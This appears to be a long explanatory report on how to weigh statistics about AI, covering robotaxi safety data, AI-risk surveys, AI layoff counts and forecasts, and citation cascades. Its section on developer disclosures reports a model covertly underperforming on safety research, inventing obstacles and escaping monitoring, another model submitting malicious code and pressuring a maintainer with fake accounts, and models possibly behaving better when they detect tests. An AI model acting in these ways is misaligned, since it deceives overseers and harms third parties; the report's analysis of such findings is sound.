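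A driverless car often has nobody in it, so fewer people can get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 percent of driverless vehicles in reported crashes were empty. Among the more serious crashes involving driverless vehicles, somebody was hurt in 28 percent overall, but in 44 percent when the driverless vehicle had passengers. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 82 to about 72 percent, or to 59 percent without the correction for unreported crashes. Sending an empty car instead of one with a driver does prevent injuries, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

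Companies must report even minor bumps, so the IIHS researchers had to decide which of Waymo's reported crashes a human driver would have told the police about. They judged only 22 percent of 736 crashes, from all operators, to be reportable, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also gives 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, the difference was smaller, with 35 percent fewer reportable crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human one, but Collision Repair Mag noted that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, in which human drivers would have had about two crashes.

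The operators write the crash descriptions, and this is the weak point in the data. Jang used an AI model to judge from the descriptions which crashes were reportable, and the model rejected 18 percent of the crashes in which an airbag had gone off because the text never mentioned the airbag. If the IIHS team missed as many Waymo crashes as it found, Waymo's crash rate would still be 37 percent below the human rate. In 26 crashes the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle, but Jang's model identified it as the one that did so in only 7, which he attributed to the operators' wording.

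In January 2026 David Zipper, of MIT, wrote that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Fortune (2026) quoted him alongside Waymo's claim at the time of 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes. The IIHS study resolves much of this uncertainty for the city streets where Waymo operated. But the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a lower crash rate than that average doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober professional in a new car. Waymo acknowledges that nobody publishes the data needed to compare it with taxi drivers.

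Tesla's comparison is much weaker. In a letter published in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation to object that Tesla had counted only its crashes with airbag deployments but compared them with national data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader group that makes human drivers look worse (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla also counts a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while the regulator uses 30 seconds. Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* reported that Reuters found the statistics inflated threefold.

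Tesla's own figures show roughly how much the baseline matters. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), US drivers had one major collision every 660,000 miles by Tesla's estimate, while Tesla drivers steering manually with active safety features on had one about every 2.2 million. Switching to the second baseline would cut FSD's advantage from sevenfold to about twofold. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most valid one. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, FSD's advantage over such drivers is 40 to 69 percent. That is still substantial, but drivers choose when to switch FSD on and take over when it struggles, so the figure measures the software and its supervisor together. The safety researcher Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, thought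 the 2025 figures so seriously flawed that nobody could conclude anything useful from them.

Critics of Tesla must also choose what to compare its crashes with. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about 3.5, 4 or up to 8 times as often as people, depending on the estimate of human crash rates. The 3.5 figure is the fairest because it allows for the minor crashes that people don't report but robotaxi operators must. Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 414 airbag crashes off the highway in the first nine months of 2026 among Teslas using driver assistance, up 186 percent in a year. But the share of FSD miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36 to 42 percent. City streets have more crashes per mile, so this shift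 would raise the overall crash rate even if the software stayed the same.

### Surveys about extinction

Campaigners who warn about AI often quote surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group with donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. For its 2022 survey, the group wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, replied. Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 percent.

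Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the estimate for it should not be higher than the estimate for all of them. Different people answered the two questions, which could explain the gap, but AI Impacts found the same medians in a larger survey in 2023. The wording of the second question probably made respondents picture a particular disaster, which then seemed more likely.

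In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that half of more than 700 researchers surveyed put the risk from future AI systems at 10 percent or more. Only 162 people had answered the question that produced this result, which was about losing control. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, 162 answers are enough to estimate the respondents' views to within about 8 points, but the article's description was closer to the question whose median answer was 5 percent. The article also described the respondents as people behind the leading AI companies, although anyone with a paper at either conference could have received an invitation.

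*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and her colleagues, reports a 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers, about 15 percent of those invited. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 6 percent, if no one who ignored the invitation would have given that answer, to above 90 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but a bigger sample with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range. Wording mattered even more for automation. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116.

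People who think the danger is exaggerated can quote the same survey, because 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of those optimists also gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents were both hopeful and worried. Sceptics also cite a March 2025 report from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76 percent of 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AI as general as human intelligence. The question covered only current approaches, so a researcher who expected such AI within five years from a slightly different method could still be among the 76 percent. Like the extinction surveys, the report's survey includes only people who chose to answer, and it dates from when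 the best models could handle tasks of about an hour.

### When a developer reports bad news

Developers sometimes publish findings that make their products look worse. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring mostly missed the behaviour.

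OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent this result. But a statement against interest is better evidence that a problem exists than of how big it is, because a company can admit to the mildest version. OpenAI chose the tasks and the grading, so outsiders would need to repeat the comparison to know whether the gap is typical. Its explanation needs more caution than its measurement. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts and suggested that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. That explanation makes the model look better than simple cheating would, and OpenAI had not found the exact cause.

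In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Both organisations published accounts of the failure that October, the institute in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* and Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. The institute ran the test, so it would look better if readers blamed the model, while Anthropic made the model and would gain if they blamed the set-up.

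Anthropic noted that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, but it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute reported that no harm had resulted, a finding that suits the organisation that ran the test. Its replays are more informative. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes it harder to blame the whole incident on the model mistaking a real project for a simulated one.

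The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, a result that favours Anthropic. But their outputs mentioned being tested more often, so the models may have behaved better because they detected the test. The replays can't easily distinguish this from a real improvement, and if detection is the cause, the lower attack rate is much weaker evidence of how the models behave outside a test.

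### Whether alarm is a form of advertising

Some critics doubt that alarming disclosures go against a developer's interest. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but treats them as frightening. A developer that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to win regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. Ng invests in AI companies, so he had an interest in lighter rules.

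The criticism is strongest for claims about capability, such as OpenAI's ExploitBench score, because these also appeal to customers. Readers should give such claims little of the extra weight that statements against interest usually get, and should ask for test results from someone other than the company.

Self-interest is a poor explanation for the GPT-6 Astra finding, since customers are unlikely to want to delegate work to a model that quietly does it badly and hides this from its maker's monitors. OpenAI might still gain a reputation for candour or a better case for funding safety research, but these gains are smaller and less certain than the harm of telling customers that the product may be deceiving them. The gains also depend partly on the finding being true, because a company that invented a defect would risk its reputation if outsiders repeated the test and found nothing.

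## Jobs lost to AI and jobs said to be at risk

The most widely quoted figures on jobs lost to AI come from employers' own layoff announcements. Economists also measure how many people work in jobs that AI might affect, and banks, politicians and AI companies forecast how many jobs it will eventually take. People often quote one kind of figure to support a claim that only another kind could support.

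### How Challenger compiles its count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. According to CME Group (2026), the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. AI has had its own category since 2023. A job cut counts as AI-attributed if the employer named AI as a reason, whether or not AI actually caused it.

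Challenger, Gray & Christmas decides which job cuts to count as AI cuts, and its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes two of those decisions. Visa announced a 7 percent staff reduction and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, so the firm counted those cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, and the hospital called that misleading. Challenger put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which it leaves out of the AI total. That category is usually small, but in 2025 it held 20,219 cuts, more than a third as many as the AI category.

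| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's share of job cuts rose from 4.5 to 24 percent partly because federal cuts had raised the 2025 total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Without them, AI's share for 2025 would have been 6 percent. The number of AI-attributed cuts still doubled in seven months, so the increase is real, but the rise in share overstates it.

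One company can also dominate a month's total, because Challenger records all the cuts in a multi-year plan when the employer announces it. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, named AI among the reasons for the cuts it plans to make by 2030, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Blumenfeld reports 15,790 cuts in Ohio in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of them. If Challenger attributed the company's whole plan to AI, it could account for up to three-quarters of November's AI total. Spread over four years, 15,000 cuts come to about 310 a month.

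In a report on AI and jobs, Representative Foushee's office (2025) used Challenger's figures for all job cuts, rather than those attributed to AI, under a heading about AI's role in workforce reductions. It listed 153,074 cuts for October 2025 and over 1.1 million for the year to date. Employers had attributed fewer than one in 20 of that year's cuts to AI.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs's own count found 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger's total since 2023, without November, is 193,226. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts from 2025 would raise it to about 213,000, so the treatment of borderline cases could easily explain the difference. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, points out that the bank hasn't shown how it counts. The two totals agree fairly well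 on what employers announced, but that doesn't make the employers' explanations any more reliable.

Even a simple count of layoffs can be wrong. NextChapter's *Goldman Sachs Layoffs December 2026* (2026), a page offering help to people who lose their jobs, reported that Goldman Sachs was laying off about 208,000 people, although the bank employs fewer than 50,000.

### Why employers might overstate AI's role

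Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the firm that compiles the count, says naming AI "can win over investors" but drives away current and prospective employees. He thinks companies have moved from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it". He sells services to these companies and has nothing obvious to gain by questioning their candour, so his doubts deserve some weight.

In 2024, UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history (Fortune, 2024). A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had made no explicit connection between AI and the layoffs. A researcher could count the same cuts as AI-attributed or not, depending on which statement they used.

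The software company Oracle stated in its annual report that its use of AI has led to reductions in its workforce, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. This is better evidence than a remark to reporters because shareholders can sue over a misleading annual report. But Oracle attributed an unspecified number of cuts to AI, and Tech.co's headline could lead a reader to assume that AI replaced all of the roughly 21,000 people who left in a year.

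The phrase "because of AI" can also mean that a company cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was taking the money for those roles. Lichtenberg puts this year's worldwide corporate spending on AI equipment and buildings at over $1 trillion. If a company dismisses 500 people to help pay for a data center, they have lost their jobs because of AI even if it can't do any of their work. Such cuts would be weak evidence of what AI can do, and they might increase more when investment is booming than when the software improves.

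### Why they might understate it

In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to the notice that large employers must file with the state before mass layoffs, according to National Law Review. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and must then name the technology. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that after nearly a year, none of the more than 750 notices, which came from 162 employers and covered almost 28,300 workers, listed AI.

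Employers may be reluctant to cite AI on an official form, as Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) predicted before the rule took effect. Or AI may really have been a rare cause. If 4.5 percent of the 162 employers had cut jobs because of AI, matching the share of announced cuts attributed to AI nationally, the chance that none had a reason to tick the box would be less than one in a thousand. But a few big companies can account for many AI-attributed cuts, so the share of employers could be much smaller than the share of jobs. If it were 1 percent, the chance would be about one in five.

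That first year ended in March 2026, just as AI became the leading reason in Challenger's count, so the New York result mostly misses the surge that followed. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated the result in December and still described it as covering the year since the change, although 21 months had passed. Matching the state's notices since March with companies' public announcements would be more informative. Any company that blamed AI in front of investors but left the box blank would have given at least one incomplete account.

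Employers can also reduce their staff without laying anyone off. A company with 1,000 employees and turnover of 15 percent loses 150 people in a year. If it uses AI to avoid replacing half of them, it has eliminated 75 jobs that won't appear in the layoff figures from Challenger or New York. Goldman's count also leaves out hiring freezes and natural departures. In an August 2025 New York Fed survey of businesses in and around New York City, very few reported layoffs due to AI, but some had scaled back hiring because of it, and respondents expected more of both.

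Goldman has tried to estimate the total effect, including slower hiring. Its model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026. Announced job cuts attributed to AI have averaged nearly 13,000 a month this year. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Goldman subtracts jobs that AI creates and the announcements include cuts planned for later years. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think either figure is wrong by a factor of ten.

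### What surveys of workers show

Figures for the whole economy are too imprecise to show how many jobs are lost to AI. The official count of US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government cut its estimates for the previous two months by a combined 78,000. Sampling error alone can move a monthly estimate by more than 100,000, so a loss of 11,000 jobs a month would be undetectable. Researchers therefore have to look at particular occupations and age groups.

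The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households. In October 2025 Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and their colleagues measured how far the mix of occupations had moved since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their index is the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. For example, if the split between offices, shops and factories goes from 50, 30 and 20 percent of workers to 45, 30 and 25 percent, the index is 5.

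Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations had changed only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and some of the shift had begun before the release. The share of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had barely moved, and updates into early 2026 showed no clear break. The lab's index would show a general upheaval, but it can't show a change confined to a small group.

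### What payroll records show

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with, and compared age groups. Their August 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to young people in less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

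That 13 percent is a relative shortfall, not the share of jobs that disappeared. The researchers compared workers within the same firm at the same time. Suppose a firm starts with 100 young programmers and 100 young maintenance workers, and later has 85 and 105. The number of programmers has fallen by 15 percent, but it is 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the number of maintenance workers. In the original data, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 6 percent from late 2022 to July 2025, and much of the 13 percent came from growth in less exposed jobs.

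When workers are compared within one firm, a bad year for the firm can't explain the gap, because it affects both groups. A shock to one occupation across many firms could still explain it. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. The Stanford team found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

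The gap seems to have widened since. Faisal describes an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found employment in this group about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If the lab calculated the two figures in the same way, the shortfall grew by nearly half in a year. Any temporary effect of the hiring boom should have faded by then, so the increase is some evidence that AI is a cause.

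The Yale and Stanford results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 2 million workers aged 22 to 25 were in the most exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall would be 380,000 people, or about 0.24 percent of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs. Even if all of them moved to other occupations, Yale's index would rise by about a quarter of a point, too little to notice. The baselines also differ, since Yale compares the present with earlier waves of technology, while Stanford compares groups of workers within the present wave.

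Outsiders can check the Yale study more easily than the Stanford one, because the government publishes the household survey's anonymous records and anyone can use them to recalculate Yale's index. Other researchers can't rerun the Stanford study without permission from ADP, which owns the records. ADP has no obvious reason to want AI's effect to look large or small, but its customers aren't a random sample of employers. Both teams sorted occupations with measures that came largely from OpenAI and Anthropic. Errors in those measures would usually blur the difference between exposed and unexposed workers, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

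Recent comments on the official data fit this picture. Elena Magrini, an economist at the job-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that there was no sign of AI replacing workers "en masse". Goldman had concluded in August that AI's drag on hiring was clearly visible but limited to a few industries and groups of workers, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Both assessments could be right, although the articles' headlines seem to contradict each other.

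### How tasks become jobs in a forecast

Forecasts usually start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Researchers decide which tasks AI could do, add them up by occupation, and apply a rule for when an occupation with many such tasks loses jobs. In a well-known 2023 paper, researchers mostly from OpenAI counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality of the work. They estimated that about 19 percent of US workers had at least half of their tasks exposed. This figure estimates what the technology could speed up and does not predict changes in employment.

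In March 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani classified 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET as exposed to AI, and assumed that AI could handle them up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale. They also assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs with at least half of their work exposed, and assist workers in jobs with 10 to 49 percent exposed. On those assumptions, AI could replace workers in 7 percent of US jobs and assist workers in 63 percent.

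Every step involves a choice that could change the result. Suppose that 7 workers in 100 have jobs in which at least 50 percent of the work is exposed, and another 10 have jobs in which 40 to 49 percent is. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 40 percent would raise the number counted as replaced from 7 to 17, with no change in the technology. The limit on difficulty came from a judgement about the models of early 2023, which could do far less than those of 2026.

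The rule also leaves out demand, and a list of tasks can't show how demand will change. If AI does half the work of ten accountants, a firm with a fixed amount of accounting to do needs only five of them. But if cheaper accounting doubles the firm's business, it still needs ten.

Goldman has since raised its estimate, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In August 2025 the bank estimated that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. By June 2026 Briggs put the figure at about 9 percent, or 15 million people over a decade. His October note estimated up to 9 percent, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3. The new figure is well within the range Goldman gave in 2025, and the bank's assumption that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15 percent hadn't changed.

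The wording changed more than the number. In June, Briggs first described the 15 million as workers who would move to new positions. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) then presented a possibility as a prediction and job changes as job losses. By October, Briggs's note called the workers "displaced".

Displacement need not mean lasting unemployment. Fifteen million people displaced over ten years is 125,000 a month. If each took six months to find another job, 750,000 more people would be out of work at any time, which would raise the unemployment rate by less than half a percentage point. Some could take much longer to find work. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that workers aged 35 and over are most affected, taking about five weeks longer to find a job.

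Briggs also expects the timing to be uneven. He found that in past decades employers shed routine jobs mostly during recessions. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point the national unemployment rate rose. If he is right, months with low numbers in Challenger's count are weak evidence about the eventual total, but his forecast is also hard to test while the economy is healthy. A recession in which exposed occupations lost no more jobs than others would be strong evidence against it.

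### Anthropic's data and its chief executive's forecast

Only Anthropic has data on what people ask its model Claude to do. Since February 2025 it has published the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses Claude to match conversations to O*NET tasks without staff reading them. According to the first release, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, and for at least three-quarters of the tasks in about 4 percent.

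Usage data improve on guesses about what AI could do, because they record what people try to do with it. But they cover one company's customers, many of them programmers, and a task can appear in the data even if only students ask about it. Anthropic publishes summary tables, so outsiders can analyse the totals but can't check the conversations to see whether Claude sorted them correctly.

In March 2026 two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combined the company's usage data with the government's household survey. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, and only suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed jobs. Anyone can reanalyse the public employment data, but the exposure measure relies on Anthropic's records. The results agree with Yale's finding of stability and Stanford's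 finding about young workers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much more dramatic forecast in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The forecast may help advertise Anthropic, although it also invites taxes and regulation. It is one person's judgement with no published model behind it, so readers can't check its steps as they can Goldman's.

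Readers can at least compare the forecast with unemployment so far. The rate was 4 percent in November 2026, a year and a half after the forecast, which runs until 2030. Reaching 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed people. Employers have attributed about 214,000 job cuts to AI since 2023, so the forecast requires either a sudden acceleration in cuts or a collapse in hiring. Both are possible given how fast AI is improving, but the evidence so far doesn't point to either.

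Amodei's figures seem to have spread without his name. Giella quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who is promoting a bill on AI layoffs, as saying that "experts project" unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within five years. Hawley doesn't name the experts, but the range matches Amodei's. If it came from Amodei, Hawley's only source is the head of an AI company.

### The Senate report's 100 million jobs

In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education and labor, led by Bernie Sanders, forecast that AI, automation and robotics could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. That is more than six times Goldman's figure of 15 million, also over ten years. The projection included the jobs of 89 percent of fast food workers, 64 percent of accountants and 47 percent of truck drivers.

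The staff got these percentages by using a model based on ChatGPT to estimate how much of each occupation's work machines could take over. A language model can be useful for sorting thousands of tasks, and the 2023 exposure paper used one alongside human judges. But its answers depend on the wording of the question and the version of the model. Comparing its judgements with human ones can't show whether the jobs will go, and a ten-year projection can't yet be checked against what happens. The precision of "47 percent" comes from the model's output and isn't evidence that the figure is accurate.

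The staff's examples of jobs already lost also need care. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Sanders's office, lists 27,000 layoffs at Amazon since 2022 together with a message in which the company told employees it expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce. Amazon announced those layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023, while the message dates from June 2025 and is about the future. Both facts are correct, but putting them in one sentence suggests that AI caused the layoffs. Sanders wants a shorter working week and a tax on robots, and a larger threat to jobs strengthens the case for both.

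### November 2026 in all three kinds of figure

The table shows each kind of figure for the same month. The forecasts cover a decade, so the table spreads them evenly across those years, though nobody expects an even spread.

| Kind of figure | November 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons (Challenger) | 20,992 cuts | Announced plans that named AI, some lasting until 2030 |
| Measured employment (government) | 6,000 fewer jobs; 4% unemployment | The net change in all jobs, whatever the cause |
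| Forecast (Goldman) | About 125,000 workers | People AI might move out of their jobs |
| Forecast (Senate staff) | About 830,000 jobs | Jobs that AI, automation and robots might replace |

Challenger's figure supports the claim that more employers outside technology are willing to name AI as a reason for job cuts, since consumer goods companies and insurers drove the November increase, but not the claim that 20,992 people lost their jobs to AI that month. The government usually records between 1.5 and 2 million layoffs and dismissals a month, so a headline saying that AI caused 28 percent of layoffs would overstate AI's share by a factor of more than 20 even if every employer had told the truth.

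The 6,000 drop in total payrolls can't show how many jobs AI destroyed, because millions of people start and leave jobs every month. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment fell in the same month. The total rules out very large losses without equally large gains elsewhere. To support a claim about AI, an economist needs a comparison like Stanford's, which so far supports only the narrower claim that young people in occupations exposed to AI are losing ground.

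One month's figures can't refute a ten-year forecast, but if job losses start below the forecast pace, they have to speed up later for the forecast to come true. If the 100 million job losses forecast by the Senate staff were spread evenly over ten years, about 11 million would have come in the 13 months since their report. Unemployment was 4.4 percent just before the report came out and is now 4 percent. Even allowing for people who have stopped looking for work, who don't count as unemployed, most of those 11 million people either kept their jobs or found others very quickly.

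## Tracing a figure back to its origin

Senator Hawley credited an unemployment forecast to "experts," so his listeners couldn't tell whether it came from fifty of them or from one. Repetition makes a figure look better supported, even if everyone copied it from the same place. This happens in a citation cascade, where each person who repeats a claim relies on the previous person instead of the evidence.

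### How sensible people settle on a wrong answer

Repetition can mislead people even when everyone is careful and honest. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new product. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

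Suppose the product is good, and each person's private evidence is right 60 percent of the time. The first person has only his own evidence, so he follows it. The second person can infer his evidence from his choice. If her own evidence agrees, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and she tosses a coin. They will both be right 48 percent of the time, both be wrong 28 percent of the time, and make different choices 24 percent of the time.

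If the first two people agree, the third should copy them whatever her own evidence suggests, because their choices probably reflect two separate pieces of evidence, which together outweigh hers. Nobody can then infer her evidence from her choice, so the fourth person is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person decides as if she were first. After ten people, the chance that nobody has started copying is less than one in a thousand.

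The ratio of right to wrong outcomes is therefore 48 to 28, so the crowd settles on the right answer 63 percent of the time and the wrong one 37 percent. One person alone would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so the crowd does only slightly better. If a hundred people pooled their evidence and took a majority vote, they would be right about 97 percent of the time. By the measure used earlier for company reports, the agreement of a hundred people in a cascade has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, compared with 1.5 for one person's evidence.

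In the model, one new piece of public evidence, no better than what each person already has, is enough to break a cascade, because it makes the next person consult her own evidence again. Statistics seem harder to dislodge, probably because most people who repeat them have no evidence of their own and never see the correction. Repetition isn't a sign that a claim is false, though. In their survey of later research, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note that learning from other people can also combine information efficiently.

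### A muscle disease and 220,553 citation paths

Scientists cite their sources, so readers can trace how a scientific claim spread. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the muscle. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched an index of medical research for every English-language paper that addressed the claim. He found 242 papers, with 675 relevant citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with original data.

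Greenberg then counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C. By this count, 220,553 paths supported the claim and 28 criticised it.

The support rested on very little data. The four leading papers with supporting data all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results. Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, found no affected fibres in 28 of 35 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The four supporting papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, which Greenberg called citation bias. Rivalry between laboratories can't fully explain it, because two of the neglected papers came from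 the same laboratory as the four supporting ones.

He named three other distortions:

- Amplification means citing papers that contain no data on the claim, such as reviews. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of all the paths.
- Diversion means citing a paper but changing its meaning. One study found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, and three later papers cited it as confirmation.
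- Invention includes "dead end" citations, to papers that never made the statement, and "transmutation", in which a hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone. One paper proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it as showing that they come first.

Greenberg also simulated what would have happened if every paper that supported the claim had cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the network. He studied only one claim, which he had chosen himself, so his results show how a weak claim can gain authority but not how often this happens.

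Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) found similar distortions in a much larger literature. For *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, they collected 3,693 documents stating, or cited as stating, that irrigated farming produces 40 percent of the world's crops or takes 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw. Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Roughly 80 percent of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60 percent of those for the water figure, ended without reaching original data.

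The team then recalculated both shares from the available data. Irrigation's share of wheat and maize ranged from 18 to 50 percent and was usually below 40. Its share of water withdrawals ranged from 45 to 90 percent, but most estimates fell between 70 and 85. The familiar crop figure is therefore probably too high and the water figure, if anything, slightly low. A broken trail of citations shows that nobody has good grounds for a number, but not whether the number is too high or too low.

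### Counterfeit goods and the FBI's missing study

Figures in press releases often can't be traced to their origin. In 2008 Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor of federal agencies, to examine estimates of the harm that counterfeit and pirated goods do to the US economy. GAO reported in *Intellectual Property* (2010) that it couldn't trace three of the most widely cited figures to any data.

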